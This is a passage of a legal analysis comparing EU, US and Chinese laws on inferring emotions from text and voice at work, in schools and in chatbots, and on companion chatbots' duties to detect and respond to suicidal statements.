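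The best-documented enforcement case on emotion recognition at work predates the AI Act. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection law by using AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers from their voices. It fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The Forum points out that the authority stressed employees' subordinate position, much as recital 44 does, but didn't explicitly classify the voice recordings as biometric data. Authorities could apply similar reasoning to chat messages, since this one acted without calling the data biometric.

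### California's wider wording

California's AB 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bans employers from using workplace surveillance tools with artificial intelligence to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state. It also bans the use of such tools to collect neural data, which come from measuring nervous system activity. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

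The definition of a surveillance tool includes nearly any system that collects employees' data, communications, biometrics or behaviour without a person observing them directly. The ban itself doesn't mention biometrics, so from January it appears to be illegal for California employers to use software that collects chat messages and scores them for mood.

ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the law differently, saying that it bans predictions of workers' emotional states from their biometric data. An employer could also point out that the bill's sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions, described emotion recognition in terms of facial expressions, heart rate, skin conductance and tone of voice.

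The bill's wording and history both support the wider reading. In April 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that amendments had moved the bill towards "largely technology neutral language". The committee's examples of workplace surveillance included Teramind's tone alerts.

Even on the wider reading, employers could argue that the law doesn't cover some uses of text. AB 1883 refers to "an individual's emotional state", so a company that sees only a team's average mood might argue that it learns nothing about any individual. That argument is weak if the software first scores each person's messages, and weaker still if a manager can work out one person's score from the average. An employer might also argue that a simple word list isn't artificial intelligence because it applies fixed rules. The law's definition requires a system that can infer from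 its input how to generate outputs, and lawyers could argue either way about whether a program that only adds up word scores does this. If word lists are exempt, employers could keep using them, even though they are the method most likely to misread a joke.

Employers can probably keep using classifiers for threats or harassment, because these detect conduct rather than emotions. Predicting who will resign is probably legal too, unless the prediction relies on inferred emotions. Depression scores are harder to classify, because depression is an illness, but software that calculates a score from sad or hopeless language would almost certainly have to infer an emotional state to do so.

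### The safety clause

AB 1883 doesn't prohibit a surveillance tool that an employer uses "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Lawyers disagree about whether this creates an exception for safety. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, think it does, so an employer could infer emotions for safety. Barnes & Thornburg read it as allowing a tool, for safety or any other purpose, only if the tool doesn't fall under the ban.

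The wording slightly favours an exception, because otherwise the clause permits only what the law never banned. The legislative history is inconclusive. The April version allowed safety tools only if they contained no AI that inferred emotional states. The legislature later dropped that condition, perhaps to create an exception or perhaps only to shorten the text. However, legislatures sometimes add a clause just to reassure people, and the committee said the original clause was there to make clear that the bill didn't ban surveillance technology in general.

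The outcome matters for text because an exception would let an employer score every chat message for despair or rage and say that it wanted to prevent suicide or violence. The Commission's guidelines would require a comparable use of voice analysis to be strictly necessary and would forbid reuse of the results, but AB 1883 contains neither condition. Without an exception, an employer could still search messages for explicit threats or plans, because that doesn't require inferring anyone's feelings.

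A separate exemption covers developing aircraft for the national airspace and developing products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only where the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract, so a defence contractor couldn't rely on it just to measure staff morale.

### Who can enforce the California law

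The Labor Commissioner can investigate employers, issue citations and sue, and public prosecutors can also bring cases. Sources disagree on whether employees can sue for themselves. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* says that Senate amendments removed their right to do so, but the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) says that the bill creates such a right.

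The enacted text fits the first account better, since it authorises only the commissioner and prosecutors to enforce the law. But it also lists employees among those who may recover a penalty, so their lawyers could argue that employees can sue too. California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for some labour-law penalties on the state's behalf, might give them another way to do so.

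Employers face a penalty of up to $500 per violation. Barnes & Thornburg note that the total could grow quickly if the authorities count violations per employee, per use or per incident. Suppose a company scores the messages of 5,000 employees who each send 40 a day. Its maximum penalty would be $500 if the whole programme counted as one violation, $2.5 million if each employee did, and $100 million for a single day if each message did. A court is unlikely to accept the $100 million figure, but a $500 penalty would not deter a company of that size. Courts can also award punitive damages and lawyers' fees, and order the employer to stop.

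AB 1883 covers private and government employers, including school districts and public universities. A district couldn't score its teachers' emails for mood, but the law doesn't stop it from scoring pupils' emails, because pupils aren't employees. Independent contractors also seem to be unprotected. The April version of the bill included them, but business groups objected, and the enacted version refers only to employees.

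California seems to be unusual among US states. Tobey and colleagues write that other states have workplace surveillance laws, but that California's specific references to emotion detection and neural data set it apart. New York, for example, requires employers to tell new employees about electronic monitoring, but an employer that gives the notice can still score their messages. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center calls employers' use of electronic monitoring and management by algorithm "the wild west". She says there are no rules at all, which is a slight exaggeration, but few of the existing rules concern what employers infer about workers' feelings.

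### The stricter rule for platform workers

The EU's clearest rule on text is in *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, which covers only people who work through digital labour platforms. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

Article 7 of the directive bans platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to infer that state from other personal data. These bans aren't limited to biometric data, so they cover written messages. A separate rule bans platforms from using these systems to process data about private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives.

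Suppose a courier writes to a colleague in the app's chat, "third cancelled order tonight, I'm losing it". The platform's monitoring software isn't allowed to process that private conversation, which rules out scoring it for anger. If the courier sends the same sentence to the platform's support desk, the message probably isn't a private conversation, and a support agent can read it. But the platform still isn't allowed to run it through a monitoring system that records him as unstable and offers him fewer orders.

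The directive also avoids some arguments about definitions, because "psychological state" is broader than "emotion" and would be hard to read as excluding a low mood or burnout. The article separately forbids inferring workers' state of health, which covers depression. It contains no medical or safety exception, so a platform couldn't use automated monitoring to look for suicidal drivers, even with good intentions. This is a drawback of a simple rule, though the platform could still offer every driver a helpline.

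The directive's list of banned data processing mostly leaves out workers' intentions, but platforms may not process data to predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or bargaining collectively. Predicting that a courier will soon switch to a competitor isn't obviously banned, as long as the prediction doesn't use data about how he feels.

Unlike the AI Act, a directive has to be written into national law before workers can generally rely on it against a private company. Only four member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). They appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with a Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026).

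A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had passed legislation, not including Lithuania, and reported that about half of the rest were debating it. France was still drafting its law. Germany seems to be further behind. In November, Bronowicka and Kocher's *Employees without Employers* (2026) described how the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had to call on the government to present even a draft bill. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged member states to put the directive into national law quickly and fully, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Countries that don't comply risk fines.

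Couriers in the other 23 countries have some protection in the meantime. The AI Act applies directly throughout the EU, and the Commission's definition of a workplace includes self-employed people. A platform therefore can't infer couriers' emotions from their faces or voices, but the Act's ban doesn't cover emotion scores based on what they write.

### Four cases

The table shows how the three laws apply to software that infers emotions from four kinds of data, if the Commission's interpretation of the AI Act is correct and no exception applies. The entries for the directive also depend on the worker's country having passed the necessary law.

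School software that reads a student's finished essay and labels her as anxious belongs in the last row of the table, but if it records the pauses between her keystrokes as she writes the same essay and infers anxiety from those, it belongs in the second.

| What the software analyses | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | California's AB 1883, from January 2027 | EU Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
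| Faces on a webcam | Ban applies to workers and students | Ban applies to employees only | Ban applies to platform workers only |
| Typing rhythm | Ban applies to workers and students | Ban applies to employees only | Ban applies to platform workers only |
| Workplace chat messages | Ban doesn't apply | Ban appears to apply to employees | Ban applies to platform workers only |
| Student essays | Ban doesn't apply | Ban doesn't apply | Ban doesn't apply |

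## Which rules apply elsewhere, and when must companies look for distress?

A shop in the EU may use software that judges from a customer's voice whether she is angry, because the AI Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education. Since 2 August 2026, the shop has had to tell her. The European Commission says Article 50(3) requires organisations to inform people whom they expose to emotion recognition. The article exempts some systems that the law allows for detecting or investigating crime. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that giving notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful use lawful. An employer therefore can't analyse its agents' voices for anger, even if it tells them.

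The Act also classes this software as high-risk, so vendors will have to manage its risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and let people oversee it. These duties were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

Both rules depend on the Act's definition of emotion recognition, which covers only inferences from biometric data. William Fry, an Irish law firm, also links Article 50(3) to that definition. If the customer types her complaint into a chat window, the shop can score it for anger without giving her the notice required by Article 50(3). If a chatbot answers, she must be able to tell that it is a machine, but the AI Act doesn't require anyone to tell her about the anger score.

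Text software can still count as high-risk because of how an organisation uses it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and law enforcement among the areas where the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The employment category includes AI that evaluates workers' behaviour or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. A manager who judges staff by mood scores from their chat messages would probably be using a high-risk system, and from December 2027 the employer would have to tell workers and their representatives before using it. The education category mainly covers admissions, grading and cheating in tests, so software that scans essays for signs of self-harm probably falls outside it.

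### Predicting crime from a profile

One of the Act's bans does apply to text. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has forbidden AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or an assessment of someone's personality, whether that person will commit a crime. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as their behaviour or reliability, from any kind of data.

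If a police force predicts which residents will turn violent by ranking them only on how angry their posts sound, the ban should apply. Adding each person's age and neighbourhood wouldn't change that, because it is still profiling. But if a man posts that he will shoot a named councillor on Friday, software can help an officer assess him. The Act allows AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. An explicit threat is such a fact, but an angry tone is not.

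The word "solely" is open to interpretation. A police force could combine an anger score with one minor fact, such as an old complaint from a neighbour, and say it no longer relies on profiling alone. The Commission tries to prevent this in its guidelines on banned practices, which require any additional facts to be substantial and meaningful.

The Act doesn't apply to AI that governments use exclusively for national security, so an intelligence service could run the same ranking. The ban also mostly doesn't cover companies that assess the risk of crime only as a by-product of ordinary business. Insider-threat software is harder to classify because its main purpose is to predict theft or sabotage.

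### What data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments. A score that marks an employee as unhappy is therefore her personal data even if it is wrong, and she can normally ask to see it.

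The employer also needs a legal basis for calculating the score. Consent rarely works, because an employee who fears for her job can't freely refuse. Most private employers would have to rely on their "legitimate interests", which means showing that they have a genuine aim, that the analysis is necessary for it and that employees' interests don't outweigh it. An employer that wants to know which departments are overworked would probably fail the necessity test if it could learn this from overtime records and an anonymous survey.

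The GDPR also limits the reuse of personal data. If an employer collects scores to plan wellbeing support, it can't simply use them later to choose whom to make redundant, because the new purpose must be compatible with the old one or have a separate justification. Organisations must also write an impact assessment before starting any project likely to put people's rights at high risk. European regulators' warning signs include scoring people, monitoring them systematically and processing data about vulnerable groups, such as children and employees. Two signs are usually enough to require an assessment, and mood scoring at work or school has all three.

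Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, which would include a dismissal but not a helpline banner. The rule may still apply if a manager signs the dismissal letter. In *SCHUFA* (2023), which concerned a German credit agency, the court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose "flight risk" score an employer nearly always follows. That argument is much weaker if a reviewer reads the surrounding messages and often overrules the software.

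The Hungarian authority's 2022 decision on Budapest Bank shows how these rules work in practice, although it concerned voice rather than text. The bank used software to analyse recorded customer service calls for keywords and emotions. It used the results to monitor the quality of its agents' work and to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. It told callers that it recorded them, but not that software would assess their emotions. It relied on legitimate interests without properly weighing them against those of callers and staff. The bank had identified the risks in its own impact assessment but offered no real solution to them.

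The fine was 250 million forints, then about €650,000. Almost none of the authority's reasoning depends on sound.

### When is a mood health data?

The GDPR gives extra protection to health data, including information about mental health. Organisations may process such data only under one of a short list of exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. A diagnosis of depression is clearly health data, but the law has no explicit rule on whether a software guess that someone seems sad is too.

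Three rulings by the Court of Justice suggest that many guesses about people count as sensitive data, though none concerned emotion recognition. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian official had to declare his partner's name for publication online. The court held that the name was sensitive data because readers could deduce his sexual orientation from it. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), it added that the protection applies even if the information is wrong and the company wasn't trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for non-prescription medicines sold only in pharmacies is health data, even though the customer might be buying them for somebody else.

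Under this reasoning, a depression score is almost certainly health data, even when it is a false alarm, and a "burnout risk" score very likely is too. A single "annoyed" label on a complaint about a late parcel probably is not, because it reveals nothing about the customer's health. A fortnight's average of sadness scores is harder to classify. If it reveals that one employee is probably ill, *Meta Platforms* suggests that the operator's purpose, such as measuring morale, doesn't matter. A court might still limit this reasoning, since almost any diary or long chat contains hints about its writer's health.

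The exceptions do not fit monitoring well. One covers information that people have clearly made public. It applies to a post saying "I have depression", but arguably not to depression that software infers from someone's holiday posts, because that person made only the posts public. Another allows processing to save a life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. National law may add further exceptions, such as for child protection. Without such a law, a platform that scans everybody for suicide risk has a weak legal position in Europe, which helps explain why Facebook left the EU out of its original programme.

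The EU may change parts of this. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the regulation postponing the high-risk duties is part of a larger package from November 2025. The package also contains a separate proposal to amend the GDPR. An early leaked draft of that proposal would have limited the extra protection to data that directly reveal something sensitive, which could have excluded most inferred illnesses. The Commission dropped this limit before publishing the proposal.

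The published version would allow some sensitive data to remain in AI systems if developers had tried to keep such data out. This would help a company whose training data contain stray medical details, but probably not one that sets out to infer depression.

The part that is already law may make bias easier to find because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it widens the legal basis for processing data to detect certain biases. To check whether its software mistakes a dialect for anger, a vendor may need data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR also treats as sensitive.

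### What protects American consumers and pupils?

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't apply when someone tells a chatbot or a social platform that they are depressed.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most companies. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the commission accused it of sharing users' data with advertisers, including the fact that they had sought therapy. BetterHelp had promised to keep such data private. A company that makes no such promise and mentions mood analysis in its privacy policy is harder to challenge.

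Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company generally needs consent to collect such information unless the customer has asked for a service that requires it, and customers can sue over violations. A shop that inferred depression from chat messages could therefore break the law even if no customer had mentioned an illness. The law does not protect employees, and it exempts data governed by federal student-privacy law.

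California's general privacy law counts inferences about a person's "psychological trends" as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. It also covers employees, who can ask a larger company what it has inferred about them and can often have those inferences deleted. The law doesn't normally apply to public schools.

For pupils, the main federal law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974. An alert that a school keeps about a pupil is normally part of her education record, so her parents can ask to see it and to have it corrected. FERPA mostly regulates who may see records, not whether a school may create them. A school can share records with a monitoring company without parents' consent by treating the company as a "school official" under its control. It can also show them to the police in an emergency. Records that a school's own police unit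 creates for law enforcement aren't education records. Families can complain to the Department of Education, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that they can't sue under FERPA.

A second law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, seems more relevant. In programmes that the department funds, schools need consent, usually a parent's, before they can require a pupil to take part in a "survey, analysis, or evaluation" that reveals mental or psychological problems. Parents could argue that scanning a pupil's essays for signs of depression is an analysis of this kind. A school would probably reply that the law covers questionnaires and tests, not searches of existing writing.

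The federal law that requires web filters also requires schools to have a policy on monitoring minors' online activity, but it expressly doesn't require them to track any identifiable user. Schools sometimes cite this law to justify monitoring, but those that scan pupils' private messages do more than it requires.

### American laws that require a response

Several states now require companies that offer companion chatbots to detect some signs of distress. New York's law, the first, took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, and forbids companies to offer an "AI companion" without a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The official text, in New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires "reasonable efforts" to detect when a user expresses either, followed by a referral to a crisis service.

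The law also has a definition of emotion recognition that, unlike the EU's, explicitly includes text and sentiment analysis. In AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full law, this definition only helps to describe what an AI companion may be built from. The law neither requires nor restricts emotion recognition as such.

New York's law defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A general chatbot that never asks such questions could fall outside the law, even if a user tells it every day how she feels. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

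California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, has a wider definition. A chatbot qualifies if it gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service are exempt. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the company must refer them to a crisis service. The company must also have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

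From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, without identifying users. A total of 50,000 could mean 50,000 people in distress or 5,000 who each saw ten notices. A classifier that is too sensitive could also produce that total by flagging jokes and song lyrics. The law doesn't require companies to estimate false alarms or missed cases, so the reports will show very little about how well their detectors work.

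SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not define them. A company could argue that a classifier tested on messages labelled by clinicians is enough. A stricter reading would require something closer to a clinical assessment, in which the chatbot asks the user about plans and intent. The requirement appears in the section on annual reports, so it may concern only how companies count cases, which slightly favours the less strict reading.

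Other states have followed. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that every companion chatbot law the states had enacted by mid-2026 requires a response to suicidal statements. The laws in Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people, and those in Georgia and Washington also cover self-harm related to eating disorders.

Oregon's and Washington's chatbot laws take effect on 1 January 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*). Both require companies to use evidence-based or reasonable methods to identify suicidal statements, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Oregon also bans chatbots from simulating distress when a minor wants to end a conversation. Users can sue in both states, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says Washington's chatbot law allows lawsuits in the same way as the state's My Health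 My Data Act. A company in Washington could therefore be sued both for failing to identify a suicidal user and for collecting more health information than it needed to identify one.

California has since passed more child-safety laws. They include limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

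In the EU, by contrast, the Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on social platforms to monitor what users write. A platform that learns of a suspected crime threatening somebody's life or safety must tell the authorities, but a user's own suicidal thoughts normally don't trigger this duty, because it covers only crimes.

### China's rule on extreme emotions

China's rules address more than suicidal statements. The government published its Interim Measures on humanlike AI services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, but not to ordinary customer service, work assistants or educational tools.

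City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's full translation, sets out the duties in Article 13. Companies must promptly identify safety risks to users while protecting their privacy. If they find a user in an extreme emotional state, the chatbot must offer calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly shows an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the company must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, whose details it must collect when the user registers.

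Companies must also warn users who show signs of excessive dependence that they are talking to a machine. Companies could detect some of these signs from hours of use, without analysing emotions. Everyone gets a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

The December 2025 draft was more demanding. According to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, companies had to be able to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and human staff had to take over when a user explicitly proposed suicide. The final text contains neither requirement, though companies can hardly respond to extreme emotions without some way of noticing them. Without a required human takeover, a company could contact someone's mother because of a classifier's mistake before any employee has read the conversation.

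*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes the result as a minimum duty to identify and respond to risks. The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the highest, for violations that harm someone's life or health, at about $30,000. That equals two days of New York's maximum penalty. But the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service.

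### Would explicit statements be enough?

The table compares the texts as enacted. "No rule" means that the law itself contains none, although other laws may.

| | New York | California's SB 243 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to detect | Expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Extreme emotions, clear danger to life, major financial loss, excessive dependence |
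| What to do | Refer to a crisis service | Refer to a crisis service | Calm the user, offer help, contact family in serious cases |
| What to keep | No rule | No rule | Network logs, as other laws require |
| What to report | No rule | Yearly count of referrals, and protocols | Safety assessments, including how the company identifies users in danger |
| What users can delete | No rule | No rule | Their chat history |
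| Are explicit statements enough? | Probably | Probably | For contacting family, probably; for extreme emotions, probably not |

In New York and California, a company could check each message for suicidal statements, show the helpline, add one to an anonymous counter and discard the result. It wouldn't need to score anyone's mood. A short list of keywords probably wouldn't be a reasonable effort, because "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" expresses a suicidal thought without any obvious keyword. A language model can recognise that sentence without tracking the user's mood over time.

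China's rule on extreme emotions requires companies to detect more than mentions of suicide, because a user can panic or despair without mentioning it. A company could still do this by judging only the current conversation, without keeping a record of the user's mood. The rules don't define an extreme emotion, so a cautious company may set a low threshold and send calming messages to users who are only annoyed.

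Lawsuits give companies a reason to keep more data than these laws require. A company accused of ignoring a suicidal user will want to prove what its software detected and when it showed the helpline. It could keep only the time of each notice, but its lawyers may prefer to keep the whole conversation. In China, users can delete their chats, but the logs that companies must keep under other laws may still contain traces of them.

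Some people in danger neither state their intention nor sound upset, so a company might notice the risk only by keeping a record of earlier conversations, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries. The laws in New York and California don't clearly require such a record, and China's general duty to identify risks is too vague to tell whether it requires one.
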